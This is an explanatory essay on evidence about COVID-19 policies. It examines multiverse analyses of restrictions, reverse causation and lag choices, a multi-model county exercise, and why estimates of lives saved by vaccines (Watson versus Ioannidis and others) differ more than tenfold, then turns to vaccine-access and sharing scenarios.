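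Bendavid and Patel called a result "helpful" if the outcome improved after stricter responses. Of all the analyses, 42% were helpful, and no subset, such as those that used only cases, leaned clearly either way. Most of the estimates were small and not statistically significant, so chance could explain many of the results counted as helpful. They concluded that strong claims about the effects of government responses "may lack empirical support". In an essay excerpted by Harvard DBMI in *DBMI's Chirag Patel writes with Stanford's Eran Bendavid in STAT*, they wrote that they had been optimistic about finding some consistently helpful policies.

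If restrictions did nothing and the analyses were unbiased, about half of the results should link restrictions to better outcomes. Fewer did. Nine of the 14 strongest associations linked restrictions to worse outcomes, with P values below 10⁻³⁰, so chance cannot explain them. Either some restrictions made the epidemic much worse or something else linked strict rules to bad outcomes.

### Strict rules and rising cases

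Reverse causation is the obvious candidate explanation. Governments tighten restrictions when cases rise, so strict rules and bad outcomes occur together even if the rules work. Lim (2023) describes a loop in which government policy and public compliance both respond to perceived risk, which people infer from information such as recent deaths. Most policy analyses include the effect of policy on health but not the effect of health on policy.

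Chernozhukov, Kasahara and Schrimpf (2022) found a clear case of the mistake in a widely quoted review of lockdown studies. The review gave about 90% of its weight to one study that compared policy strictness with deaths at the same time. People die at least two to three weeks after infection, so a policy cannot affect deaths on the same day, and the association must come from deaths influencing policy. Conservative commentators had cited the review as definitive evidence that restrictions don't work, according to *What We’ve Learned About So-Called ‘Lockdowns’ and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022).

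Bendavid and Patel used a delay between policy and outcome, but too short a delay can reverse the sign of a policy's estimated effect. Suppose infections double every week until a lockdown begins in week 5, then halve every week, and 1% of infected people die three weeks after infection. If 8,000 people catch the virus in week 4, deaths peak at 80 in week 7, the third week of lockdown. An analyst who matches each week's rules with deaths two weeks later finds an average of 38 deaths a week for the first four weeks of lockdown and 19 for the four weeks before it, so the lockdown looks harmful. With a three-week delay, the averages swap and the lockdown looks helpful.

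Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert, a health policy researcher at Stanford, made the same criticism in *Analysis of Potential Biases and Validity of Studies Using Multiverse Approaches* (2024), a reply to the study. He called both of the study's delays implausibly short, partly because the data record when a government announced a policy, which may be earlier than when it took effect. That seems too harsh on the four-week delay, since Sharma and colleagues take 22 days as the average time from infection to death, but it is a fair criticism of the analyses that pair deaths with a two-week delay.

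Using the correct delay between a policy and its effect doesn't remove the problem. A government may lock down because rising hospital admissions lead it to expect a bad month, and that month may still be worse than average even if the lockdown helps. Model terms that adjust for lasting differences between countries don't correct for this, because the tightening and the rise in cases both happen within one country.

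The political scientists Macedo and Lee argue that nobody has shown that restrictions reduced overall mortality, and they cite the multiverse study as authoritative. They reject reverse causation as an explanation for the missing benefit, at least in the United States, because Democratic states consistently kept more restrictions than Republican ones, regardless of how severe the epidemic was. They also cite research in which local politics explained school reopening far better than the severity of the pandemic did. Yet death rates in the two groups of states diverged only after vaccines became available.

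This is a good answer for American states, because some of them were stricter for political reasons unrelated to their case numbers. It doesn't apply to the analysis of 181 countries, many of which tightened and loosened restrictions with each wave. Comparing stricter states with laxer ones also cannot show how many people would have died in a state with no restrictions. The philosophers O'Connor and Weatherall, who took part in the same exchange in Boston Review, think the evidence on such measures is still inconclusive.

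### What a share of models means

Goldhaber-Fiebert mainly objects to counting analyses at all. He simulated 2,500 models of an imaginary policy that works. About 4% were close to the correct causal model and on average found a benefit. The rest were wrong in ways that made the policy look harmful. With the settings in his code, only about 6% of all the models would show a benefit. Someone who read that share as the probability of a benefit would conclude that the policy almost certainly did harm.

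The example shows that a share of models can mislead, but not that this one did. Goldhaber-Fiebert chose which way the bias ran, and the opposite choice would make a useless policy look good. He doesn't identify which of the 99,736 analyses are credible, so his reply leaves the effect of restrictions as uncertain as before.

Some of the analyses look indefensible. About 3,000 estimate the effect of vaccine policy in early 2020 or in all of 2020, although almost no country had vaccines before the end of that year. Such estimates should have been impossible, yet 79% of them came out "harmful". Removing them would raise the helpful share only from 42% to about 43%. Goldhaber-Fiebert worries more that whatever produced these results may also have biased the rest.

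The share also depends on how often each kind of data appears. Goldhaber-Fiebert counted nine outcome series, but they measured only about three different things. The providers took their case and death counts from largely the same official reports, and one series of estimated infections was calculated from deaths. He compares this to measuring height in metres and again in feet and claiming two independent tests. Adding another series of case counts would change the 42% without adding any information about restrictions.

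Some of the weak results may come from national averages. If half the states in a country close their schools, national data record a half-strength policy, but the average of epidemics with and without closures is not the epidemic that a half-strength policy would produce. First-wave cases in the American states peaked at different times over ten weeks, so the national curve is longer and flatter than any state's. Such averaging tends to push estimated effects towards zero. A cluster of estimates near zero could therefore mean that restrictions did little, or that the data were too coarse to detect their effect.

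*Anthony Fauci failed during the coronavirus response*, an opinion piece in Sensible Medicine, took the first view. It inferred "by sheer number of model results" that the policies had most likely done nothing to change the spread. It also reported that Bendavid and Patel had tried their method on measles vaccination policies in the United States and found a benefit in every model. This check shows that the method can detect a strong effect. But governments don't start and stop measles vaccination with every wave, so the check provides little evidence about reverse causation.

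Goldhaber-Fiebert notes that the journal article reports only associations and doesn't claim to show what would have happened under other policies, though the STAT essay uses the word "effects". He recommends that researchers state and defend one causal model before they fit it. This would exclude the absurd analyses but wouldn't produce agreement. Lemoine disputed the results of Chernozhukov's study of the first American wave even though it started from a causal model.

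Social scientists have had a similar argument outside epidemiology. According to *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran a multiverse analysis of 3.6 billion combinations of analytic choices, and Auspurg objected that most of the combinations were inferior and so exaggerated the uncertainty. A multiverse analysis can show that published results depend on analytic choices, as Bendavid and Patel did, but counting results cannot show whether the better choices agree with one another.

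### Seventeen models and one American county

In the spring of 2020, Shea, Borchering and colleagues asked modellers to compare four workplace policies for an imaginary American county of 100,000 people, with 180 reported cases and six deaths by 15 May (*Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, 2023). Schools would stay closed until 15 November. The county could reopen nonessential workplaces immediately, two weeks after cases peaked, or when cases fell to 5% of the peak, or it could keep them closed for the whole six months. Sixteen teams contributed 17 models.

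The organisers ran the exercise twice because the first round showed that the teams had understood the question differently. When asked how many days workplaces would be closed if they never reopened, some teams counted from the start of the projection and others from the first stay-at-home order or the declaration of an emergency. The original threshold for the third option was 1% of the peak, which several models never reached, so the organisers raised it to 5%. They also specified that the peak meant the highest seven-day average of reported cases. The teams discussed the first results without knowing who had produced them, so that nobody would defer to a famous group, and then submitted new projections.

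Teams supplied a full probability distribution for each option and outcome, and the organisers averaged these distributions with equal weight. For example, if the chance of more than 200 deaths is 10% in one model and 50% in another, the average is 30%. The pooled medians were as follows.

| Option | Infections by 15 November | Days closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reopen immediately | 48,100 | 0 |
| Reopen two weeks after the peak | about 26,000 | 96 |
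| Reopen at 5% of the peak | about 16,400 | 129 |
| Stay closed | about 8,500 | 184 |

The individual models' estimates of infections differed widely, but all were highest for immediate reopening. The rankings of policies by deaths and hospital admissions were also largely consistent across models. The rankings by the chance of a new outbreak varied more, and the pooled estimate of that chance was 71% even with workplaces closed.

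Shea and colleagues had not expected such consistency, because people knew little about the measures at the time. But the order follows the number of days workplaces were closed, and a model will produce it as long as open workplaces mean more contacts and more contacts mean more infections. The order could be different if closures pushed people into riskier meetings at home, or if a county that avoided infections in summer had a much larger wave in winter. The projections stopped on 15 November, so they could not show most of a winter wave.

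The organisers had thought that reopening once cases fell to 5% of the peak might protect health almost as well as staying closed, with far fewer days of closure. In the pooled results, it led to nearly twice as many infections as staying closed. The set-up did not guarantee this result, so it is better evidence than the ranking.

The ranking also does not settle the county's decision. The best option for health has the most days of closure and the worst has the fewest, so an official has to weigh infections against closed workplaces, which depends on the size of the difference between options. Individual models usually covered less than half of the pooled range of uncertainty, so an official with only one model would have been too confident about the size of that difference.

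Shea and colleagues later compared the projections with 84 real counties of similar size that had kept full or partial stay-at-home orders until November. The median county reported 48 deaths, while the projected median was 73. Half of the counties had between 27 and 71 deaths, well within the projection's middle half of 12 to 228. This is a reasonable check on the projections for staying closed, but it cannot test those for the other three options, because nobody observed the same counties reopening in May. The multi-model exercise helped lay the groundwork for the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which has run similar exercises since December 2020.

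### When agreement is evidence

Averaging many models removes only some of their errors. Suppose each estimate contains an error that all the models share and an independent error of its own. For n models:

typical error of the average = √(shared² + own² ÷ n)

If the shared error is typically 20 percentage points and each model's own error is 30, a single model is typically off by 36 points. The average of 17 models is off by 21, and the average of 100,000 is still off by 20. The models' estimates would also typically be closer to their own average than to the truth.

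Agreement among models is evidence that a result doesn't depend on the assumptions that differ between them. In Sharma's experiment, the estimated effect of closing schools and universities stayed large whether the models multiplied the effects of different policies or added them, which is good reason to think the result doesn't depend on that choice. But this agreement isn't evidence that government orders mattered more than fear, because none of the models included fear as a separate cause.

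Researchers can also test robustness to the wrong modelling choices. *Researchers' Degrees-of-Flexibility and the Credibility of Difference-in-Differences Estimates* re-examined studies of whether policies to reduce movement led people to keep their distance. The estimates changed little when researchers added control variables one after another, which is the standard robustness test, but small changes to the outcome variable produced large and sometimes contradictory results.

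It is useful to check whether any model in the set could have given the opposite answer. For the number of deaths without a lockdown, the set would need to include some models in which people become much more cautious as deaths rise and others in which they hardly change their behaviour. Shea's teams made different assumptions about behaviour, and their infection totals varied widely. But when the organisers compared the models' assumptions with their results, they found no obvious explanation for the differences, so they could not tell how much of the variation came from behaviour.

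## How many lives vaccines saved in a world without them

Estimates of how many lives COVID-19 vaccines saved differ by more than a factor of ten. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated that vaccination averted 14.4 million deaths in its first year when the model was fitted to officially reported deaths, and 19.8 million when it was fitted to excess deaths. *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2025) estimated 2.5 million for the whole period it studied, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. Both teams compared reality with a world that never had vaccines. They disagree mainly about how many people would have caught the virus in that world and how many of those would have died.

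### Rerunning 2021 without the doses

Watson's team, at Imperial College London, modelled 185 countries and territories, excluding China, from 8 December 2020, when the first person received a vaccine outside a trial, to 8 December 2021. Their model defines Rt more narrowly than usual, as the number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. Rt therefore reflects contacts, restrictions and most changes in the virus, but not immunity, which the model tracks separately.

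The team first fitted the model to each country's deaths, given the vaccines it had used, to estimate how Rt had changed over time. It then removed the vaccines, kept the Rt trend, simulated the epidemic again and counted the extra deaths. The team repeated the calculation with 100 draws of the uncertain Rt and vaccine efficacy, which gave a 95% credible interval of 19.1 to 20.4 million for the larger estimate. In another run, vaccines protected recipients but did not slow the spread. By this measure, direct protection accounted for 15.5 million of the 19.8 million deaths averted, or 79%.

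The most important assumption is that Rt would have followed the same trend without vaccines. Suppose vaccines have made half of a country immune and Rt, in the narrower sense that excludes immunity, is 2. Each infected person then infects one other, and the epidemic stays level. If a modeller removes the vaccines and leaves Rt at 2, infections double with every round of transmission. But the country may have tolerated an Rt of 2 only because half of its people were immune.

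Watson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to adjust for how restrictions, movement and variants would probably have differed without vaccines, because these differences are so hard to predict. As a result, the estimated benefit is largest in countries that vaccinated many people and reopened at the same time. It is smaller in countries such as New Zealand, where strict controls kept the virus rare with or without vaccines.

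For high-income countries, the fit to reported deaths gives 6.4 million deaths averted in one year, more than three times the 2 million COVID-19 deaths in those countries from the start of the pandemic to December 2021. That many people would have died only if unvaccinated people had returned to offices and restaurants when people actually did, even as deaths rose far above anything they had seen before. The Canadian government's model made a similar assumption about behaviour. Watson's model at least keeps the restrictions that were in force, but without vaccines many governments would surely have kept them longer.

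The forecasting company Airfinity soon used the 19.8 million figure to estimate how many lives each manufacturer had saved, and the BBC reported that the AstraZeneca and Pfizer vaccines had together saved more than 12 million. Heneghan and Jefferson, in *Did Covid vaccines really save 12 million lives?*, object that models "do not fit anywhere in the pathway for establishing effectiveness". This is true, but Watson's model takes the vaccines' efficacy from other research, rather than establishing it, and calculates their effect across a whole population. The objection would apply to anyone who cited the 19.8 million as proof that the vaccines worked.

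Watson and colleagues defend their estimate by noting that the only other study they found that combined direct and indirect protection gave a similar figure for the United States. That agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic, but it does little to support the Rt trend unless the other study treated behaviour differently.

### Reported deaths and excess deaths

The choice of which deaths to fit matters much more in some countries than in others.

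| Countries | Deaths averted, fit to reported deaths | Deaths averted, fit to excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 6.35 million | 8.00 million |
| Upper-middle income | 2.91 million | 4.23 million |
| Lower-middle income | 5.08 million | 7.40 million |
| Low income | 0.02 million | 0.18 million |
| All | 14.4 million | 19.8 million |

In low-income countries, the estimate is about nine times higher with excess deaths. Few deaths there enter any register, and the World Health Organization estimated that 40% of all deaths worldwide in 2020 went unregistered. A model fitted to official counts would conclude that the virus hardly reached some of these countries. But excess deaths are also uncertain, because a country that doesn't register deaths can't count the excess either. For such places, Watson and colleagues used estimates that The Economist had produced with a statistical model,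 so they were partly fitting one model to the output of another. (The benefit in low-income countries is small on either measure because fewer than 4% of their people were fully vaccinated, a shortfall the paper also examines with scenarios in which countries reach coverage targets.)

The model estimates 3.7 million deaths during the vaccination year when fitted to reported deaths and 11.6 million when fitted to excess deaths, about three times as many, but its estimate of deaths averted rises by only 38%. This is probably because more deaths imply more past infections, so more people were already immune and fewer were left for vaccines to save. In Iraq and Sudan, the model had too few susceptible people left to reproduce the latest waves of excess deaths. Watson and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the excess-death estimates were too high or that infections there were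 deadlier than they had assumed.

"Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination" describes its estimate of 14.4 million deaths prevented as a lower bound, because official counts miss many deaths. But it is a lower bound only with respect to undercounting. If people without vaccines would have been more careful, or governments stricter, the true number for the year could be below 14.4 million, no matter how well countries had counted deaths.

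### Multiplying instead of simulating

Ioannidis and colleagues did not simulate an epidemic. They explain the calculation in the preprint that Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2024) posted under the same title, which has the same headline figures. For each age group, it amounts to this:

lives saved = vaccinated people × share who would have caught the virus × infection fatality rate × vaccine effectiveness against death

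They used seven age groups and treated care-home residents over 70 separately. They also separated the period up to November 2021, before the Omicron variant emerged, from the period after.

The fatality rates before Omicron come mostly from antibody surveys done before vaccination. They run from 0.0003% for people under 20 to 0.5% for people in their sixties, 1.8% for people over 70 outside care homes and 12% for care-home residents. For Omicron, Ioannidis and colleagues divided these rates by three. They set vaccine effectiveness against death at 75% before Omicron and 50% afterwards, to allow for fading protection and the weaker vaccines used in many countries. They assumed that without vaccines, 20% of the vaccinated would have caught the virus before Omicron, and that everyone would have caught Omicron. They also assumed that people whose first dose came after an infection got a fifth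 of the benefit.

The largest group, people over 70 living outside care homes, illustrates the calculation. It included about 469 million people, and 46% of them, or 216 million, got a dose before Omicron and before any infection. If 20% of those had caught the virus, there would have been 43 million infections and, at a fatality rate of 1.8%, some 777,000 deaths. Vaccines would have prevented 75% of these deaths, or 582,000. The preprint's table gives 544,000, which is 7% lower. The same shortfall appears in every age group for this period, as if the calculation had used an effectiveness of 70%, but the difference is far too small to matter here.

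Adding up all the groups gives 1.1 million lives saved before Omicron and 1.4 million after it. Nine-tenths of the people saved were 60 or older. The total equals one death averted for every 5,400 doses. Ioannidis and colleagues did not subtract deaths caused by the vaccines, which they estimated at about a hundredth of the deaths averted.

Like the Rt trend in Watson's model, the 20% figure depends on how people and governments would have behaved without vaccines. Ioannidis and colleagues call it very uncertain for this reason and try values from 10% to 40%. Their formula makes the assumption easier to see and change than it would be in a simulation. But they give no calculation for the 20%, and a simulation would at least show whether that many infections are consistent with a given level of contacts.

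They leave out indirect protection, arguing that protection against infection was modest and faded very quickly, and that people who felt safe after vaccination may have taken more risks and spread the virus further. But elsewhere in the preprint, they justify a low number of infections among the vaccinated by citing high effectiveness against infection in the first month and only a modest decrease by six months. If that is right, vaccines must have slowed the virus for at least part of 2021, and leaving this out makes the estimate too low.

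Critics have called the larger estimates absurd and welcomed the smaller one, though some trust neither. UnHerd (2025) calls figures such as 14 million "always implausibly high", and points out that both old and new estimates assume that vaccines saved lives. Both calculations take effectiveness as an input, so neither can be used to test whether the vaccines worked. Ioannidis and colleagues mention that evidence on effectiveness can be affected by healthy vaccinee bias: people who get vaccinated tend to be healthier to begin with, which makes a vaccine look better than it is. Even with their lowest value for effectiveness before Omicron, 40%, which allows for a good deal of such bias, they estimate that vaccines saved 580,000 lives in that period.

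The infectious disease doctor Monica Gandhi, who wrote the editorial published with the paper, defended the lower figure as evidence of "a substantial benefit", according to EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination*.

### Where a thirteenfold gap comes from

The Washington Times (2025) reported that the new estimate was about 17 million below earlier ones, but the new estimate covers almost four years and the earlier ones cover one. For roughly the same period, the new estimate is 1.1 million lives saved. Watson's estimates are 14.4 million, or 19.8 million using excess deaths, which are 13 and 18 times as high.

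| Assumption | Watson and colleagues | Ioannidis and colleagues | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections without vaccines | Simulated with the historical Rt trend | 20% of the vaccinated before Omicron | A range of 10% to 40% moves the 1.1 million to between 0.5 and 2.2 million |
| Infection fatality rate | One age pattern for all countries, with more deaths when hospitals are full | Mostly from antibody surveys | Their range moves the 1.1 million to between 0.7 and 1.7 million |
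| Effectiveness against death | Set by the vaccines each country mainly used | 75% before Omicron | A range of 40% to 85% moves the 1.1 million to between 0.6 and 1.2 million |
| Indirect protection | Included | Left out | 4.3 million of the 19.8 million |
| Deaths to be matched | Reported or excess | None | 5.4 million between Watson's two fits |
| China | Left out | Included | Little before Omicron, because the virus hardly circulated there |

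Indirect protection explains less than a quarter of the gap. Excluding it lowers Watson's estimate from 19.8 million lives saved to 15.5 million, which is 14 times the other estimate. If direct protection also accounts for 79% of the lives saved in the model fitted to reported deaths, that model's estimate falls from 14.4 million to about 11.4 million, ten times the other estimate.

The uncertainty that Ioannidis and colleagues allow for does not explain the gap either. They varied their inputs one at a time, or two at a time for a wider range. Setting the infected share, the fatality rates, effectiveness and the number of people vaccinated before infection all to the highest values they consider gives about 4.2 million lives saved before Omicron. The estimate would get close to 11.4 million only if nearly every vaccinated person had caught the virus before Omicron, with the other inputs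 still at their highest values.

Applied to the whole world, the fatality rates imply that infecting everyone once before Omicron, with no vaccines, would have killed about 14.8 million people. Watson's model, which excludes China, estimates 18.1 million deaths in a year without vaccines when fitted to reported deaths, and 31.4 million in the other fit. Agreeing on how many people would have been infected would therefore not be enough to reconcile the two studies. Some of Watson's extra deaths may come from second infections and overcrowded hospitals, but infections must also be deadlier in that model. Ioannidis and colleagues say this too, and suspect that the model's fatality rates for older people are too high.

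Death tolls give a rough test of whose fatality rates are more accurate. Ioannidis and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of the world had been infected by mid-November 2021. At their fatality rates, ignoring vaccines, those infections would have caused about 6.5 million deaths. In Watson's fit, countries other than China had about 5.5 million reported COVID-19 deaths by early December, but 18 million excess deaths. The low fatality rates therefore agree with the official counts but not with the excess deaths. Earlier in the pandemic, Science-Based Medicine's *What the heck happened to John Ioannidis* used a similar test, dividing American deaths by the entire population, as if everyone had been infected, to get a minimum fatality rate. The same calculation with the 18 million excess deaths gives 0.28% of the population in Watson's model, which is higher than the 0.19% average over all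 ages of the rates Ioannidis and colleagues used.

Ioannidis and colleagues reply that global excess deaths are too uncertain to use. Some excess deaths also had causes other than COVID-19. But the group's fatality rates would be right on average only if most of the estimated excess came from other causes or from error. That seems unlikely given how many deaths go unregistered, so the rates are probably too low for the world as a whole.

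Regional research also suggests that 2.5 million is low. Meslé and colleagues estimated that vaccines saved 1.6 million lives in 34 European countries and territories by March 2023, and Savinkina and colleagues estimated 1.18 million in Latin America and the Caribbean by May 2022. Together these come to nearly 2.8 million, without North America or Asia. Ioannidis and colleagues cite both estimates and call their own figures modestly more conservative than the European one.

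The European result is much further from Watson's. Meslé and colleagues worked from surveillance data and counted only direct protection, and 60% of the lives they estimated were saved came after Omicron appeared. That leaves about 640,000 before Omicron, whereas Watson's fit to reported deaths gives 4.3 million for the European region in one year. The 34 countries have fewer people than that region, but the gap is far too small to explain a sevenfold difference. The size of the simulated epidemic probably explains most of it. In a rerun with the historical Rt trend, the virus reaches many vaccinated people who were never exposed to it in reality, and their survival also counts as direct protection. The 79% of Watson's total that comes from direct protection therefore depends on the Rt trend almost as much as the other 21% does.

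CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* reports an estimate for 141 countries, based on deaths from all causes, that also falls between the two. The estimate covers a shorter period than either of the others but is twice what Ioannidis and colleagues found for the whole period before Omicron.

### When transmission falls in the world without vaccines

*Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* (He, Ali and colleagues, 2022) varied the assumption that Watson's team kept fixed. He's team fitted a model to reported deaths in 12 countries up to 14 November 2021 and then set vaccine efficacy to zero. With the historical transmission rate, they estimated that vaccines had saved up to 1.8 million lives there. In the United States, 1.1 million people would have died between January and mid-November instead of 417,000.

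They then lowered transmission in the world without vaccines, starting on 16 April 2021, to allow for people taking fewer risks. They tried cuts of 0, 10, 15, 20 and 50%. They concluded that ignoring this caution generally led to only a minimal overestimate of the deaths vaccines averted, unless the cut was more than about 25%. With larger cuts, some estimates of deaths averted were negative, meaning that fewer people died without vaccines than with them, because the cut in transmission saved more lives than the vaccines had.

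Whether a 20% cut matters should depend on how fast the virus would otherwise spread. The final-size equation implies that lowering R from 3 to 2.4 reduces the share of people eventually infected from 94% to 88%, while the same percentage cut from 1.3 to 1.04 reduces it from 42% to about 8%. The finding by He and colleagues is therefore plausible for an epidemic growing fast in a population with little immunity, but it may not carry over to a country where the virus was barely spreading. None of their five scenarios lies between 20% and 50%, the range in which the estimates start to become unreliable.

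The realistic values seem to lie in that range. In *The effect of COVID-19 vaccination in Italy*, Marziano, Guzzetta and colleagues (2021) calculated how much people would have had to reduce their contacts for Italy's epidemic to follow its real course during the first half of 2021 without vaccines. At the end of June, Italians had 48% of their pre-pandemic contacts. Without vaccines they could have had only 35%, which is 27% fewer. To keep infections at their historical level, Italy would thus have needed a cut slightly above the limit that He and colleagues give for their own results.

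Without vaccines, Italy would have had about 12,100 more deaths (95% interval 6,600 to 21,000) even if people and governments had cut contacts enough to keep the number of infections the same, because more of the infected would have been old or ill. In this scenario, the rest of the vaccines' benefit is the freedom to meet more people. Italy would also have entered the summer in a weaker position, because R would have been 2.6 instead of 1.9 if everyone had gone back to their old contacts on 30 June.

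*Anatomy of the first six months of COVID-19 vaccination campaign in Italy* covers about the same months with another model and estimates that vaccines averted 49 deaths per 100,000 people, or about 29,000 deaths. In its simulation without vaccines, Italy still partly reopens in late April, and a wave of infections follows that vaccination prevented. The models differ in other ways, but much of the difference between 29,000 and 12,100 probably reflects how they treat that reopening. Without vaccines, the government could have accepted the extra 17,000 or so deaths or kept people apart for longer. Neither estimate can be called correct without an assumption about which it would have chosen.

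### Governments that follow a rule

It is easier to estimate what restrictions Italy would have imposed without vaccines than it is for most countries, because from November 2020 Italy set restrictions by formula. Each week, the health ministry assigned every region to a white, yellow, orange or red zone, with rules ranging from mild to near-lockdown. *An epidemic model for SARS-CoV-2 with self-adaptive containment measures* includes this procedure in its simulation, so the simulated restrictions change in response to the epidemic.

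The model covers July 2021 to March 2022, leaving out Omicron, and compares the real vaccine rollout with a faster and a slower one. It has no run entirely without vaccines. Cases, hospital occupancy and restrictions are all lower with the faster rollout than with the real one, and higher with the slower one. Part of the benefit of faster vaccination is therefore looser restrictions. The faster rollout lowers the average share of general hospital beds occupied by COVID-19 patients by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the rule the government follows.

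The choice of rule affects how large that part is. A rule that tightens restrictions when R rises acts earlier than one that waits for hospital beds to fill. With the real rollout, the early rule keeps occupancy 4.2 points lower in general wards and 3.4 points lower in intensive care, but an index of restrictions is about 40% higher. With the slower rollout, waiting for beds to fill roughly doubles hospital occupancy compared with the other rules, while restrictions are only 15% to 29% lower than under the two rules based on case numbers. The number of lives a vaccine saves therefore depends on whether the government acts early, even if the virus and the doses are the same. If a government always kept its hospitals at the same occupancy, nearly all the benefit of a faster rollout would be looser restrictions.

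Such a rule has limits when applied to a world with no vaccines. Italy changed its formula several times, partly because vaccination had made the older versions seem too strict. If no vaccine had been expected, it might have tightened restrictions, or given up on them because nobody could say when they would end. The simulation would follow whatever formula the modeller chose.

### Caution that delays deaths until a vaccine arrives

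Without vaccines, stricter rules and more cautious behaviour would only have delayed some deaths until after 2021, because many of the people who avoided the virus that year would have caught it later. Watson's study covers one year, so assuming extra restrictions in its no-vaccine scenario could have pushed deaths past its final date and made the vaccines look less useful than they were.

Atkeson and Kissler (2024), in *The Impact of Vaccines and Behavior on US Cumulative Deaths from COVID-19*, modelled the United States over a longer period and assumed that people become more careful as deaths rise. They estimated that caution and vaccines together saved close to 800,000 lives compared with a world where no vaccine was developed. According to Brookings, which published the paper, 1.98 million Americans would have died over four years instead of 1.18 million. A study by He and colleagues,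 which fixed transmission at its historical rate, found that 686,000 lives were saved by mid-November 2021. Including people's responses in the model seems to spread the benefit over several years rather than eliminate it.

The 800,000 for one country would also be almost a third of the 2.5 million that Ioannidis and colleagues found for the world. They do expect most of the lives saved to be in rich countries, but such a large share is another sign that their total may be low.

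Those 800,000 lives can't be credited to vaccines alone. In an earlier working paper with nearly the same title, Atkeson found that if Americans had dropped all caution before vaccines became widely available, the vaccines would have come too late to save many people, since most would already have caught the virus. Without vaccines, caution would mainly have postponed infections. Removing either one from the model therefore removes most of the benefit, and adding the two losses would count many of the same lives twice. Atkeson also found that modest changes in how strongly people react to deaths, within the range that fits the American data, significantly changed the cumulative death toll.

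## Vaccines for more people, sooner

A scenario with better access to vaccines is harder to define than one without vaccines. The modeller has to choose a coverage level, a date, who is vaccinated first and where the doses come from. Studies of unequal access make these choices differently, so their results can look comparable even though the studies address different questions.

### 20% and 40% by the end of 2021

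COVAX, an international scheme for buying and distributing COVID-19 vaccines, aimed to fully vaccinate 20% of people in poorer member countries by the end of 2021. The World Health Organization (WHO) set a target of 40% for every country by the same date. Besides modelling a world without vaccines, Watson and colleagues modelled one in which countries met these targets. They estimated that meeting the 20% target in the 41 countries that missed it would have averted 156,900 deaths, and that meeting the 40% target in the 96 countries that missed it would have averted 599,300.

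According to the model, meeting the 20% vaccination target in low-income countries would have averted an additional 45% of deaths, and meeting the 40% target an additional 111%. These are percentages of the 180,300 deaths that vaccines were estimated to have averted in those countries, not of the deaths that occurred. Meeting the 20% target would have averted another 81,750 deaths, and meeting the 40% target another 200,000. Low-income countries had about 1.09 million excess deaths from the start of the pandemic to December 2021, so the targets would have prevented 7.5% and 18% of those. The published percentages are high mainly because so few people in these countries had been vaccinated.

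To simulate a target, the team multiplied a country's daily doses by a constant factor, chosen so that coverage reached the target on 8 December 2021. A country that reached 4% would get ten times its actual doses each day under the 40% target. The simulated rollout still starts on its historical date, and it stays slow until the autumn if the real one did.

This matters because low-income countries received most of their doses late. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* (Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2023) reports that they had given 3.6 doses per 100 people by 1 October, and Watson's totals imply about 10 per 100 by 8 December. Roughly two-thirds of the doses therefore came in the last ten weeks. Many of the scenario's extra doses also arrive in those weeks, too late to avert many deaths before the study ends. Reaching 40% at a steady pace from January would probably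 have saved more lives.

The order of vaccination also affects the result. Watson and colleagues assumed that every country vaccinated the people most at risk first, then worked down by age. The Economist's *Covid-19 vaccines saved an estimated 20m lives during their first year* calls this a "tenuous foundation". Only 3.5% of Africans are 65 or older, so vaccinating 5% of the population in strict age order would protect most of them. In the model, many of the extra doses then go to younger people, who rarely die of COVID-19. This helps explain why the 40% target raises coverage in low-income countries nearly twelvefold but only about doubles the deaths averted. If these countries actually gave many early doses to younger people, vaccines saved fewer lives there than the model estimates, but extra doses for older people could have saved more than it estimates.

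### American doses or an American start date

Gozzi and colleagues separated the effect of having more doses from the effect of starting earlier. They modelled 20 low-income and lower-middle-income countries from October 2020 to October 2021. In one scenario, each country vaccinates at the same daily rate per head as the United States. In another, each country starts when the United States did, on 14 December 2020, but gets no more doses than it really had. The actual start dates were one to four months later.

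With the American rate, between 54% and 94% of the deaths would not have happened, depending on the country. With only the American start date, the range is 6% to 50%. These are shares of the deaths under the actual rollout, so they can't be compared with Watson's 45% and 111%. The European Union's rate gives 40% to 90%, and Israel's gives 60% to nearly 100%, so the estimate also depends on which rich country's rate is used.

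An earlier start would have helped most in countries with plenty of doses to bring forward. Morocco, which had fully vaccinated more than half of its people by October 2021, would have averted half of its deaths by starting about two months earlier. Zambia would have started four months earlier, but it had so few doses that this would have saved no more than about 4,000 people. Indonesia began only a month after the United States, so an earlier start would have saved about 38,000 lives, compared with 149,000 from vaccinating at the American rate.

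Both scenarios keep each country's restrictions as they were, but with American vaccine coverage, Morocco or Indonesia might have relaxed theirs as the United States did. Gozzi and colleagues also estimated how much stricter, with the doses it actually had, each country would have needed to be to save as many lives as vaccinating at the American rate. Over four months, transmission would have had to fall by a further 15% to 70%. With only two months of extra measures, Pakistan would have needed a 30% cut and Ghana a 90% cut, which is hardly possible.

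### Sharing a fixed supply

Both studies add doses without taking them from another country. In Watson's results, each 10,000 doses averted about 46 deaths in high-income countries and 26 in low-income ones, while each 10,000 extra doses needed to meet the 40% target would have averted only about 4. The figure of 46 is an average over all the doses rich countries used, including those for their oldest residents, so sharing the doses meant for healthy young adults would have led to far fewer than 46 extra deaths per 10,000. The averages therefore can't show that moving doses from rich countries to poor ones would have increased total deaths. A modeller can test whether sharing saves lives only by holding the supply fixed and moving the doses.

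*Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) models vaccine sharing among 152 countries. In its "full sharing" scenario, the world pools its doses from the start of 2021 and divides them in proportion to the number of eligible people in each country who are still unvaccinated. If restrictions stay as they were, this prevents 1.3 million deaths by the end of the year, or 13%. Deaths fall by 39% in low-income countries and by 25% in lower-middle-income ones, but rise by 22% in high-income countries, where infections rise by 43%. Deaths there rise less than infections because most older people are still vaccinated before the extra infections occur.

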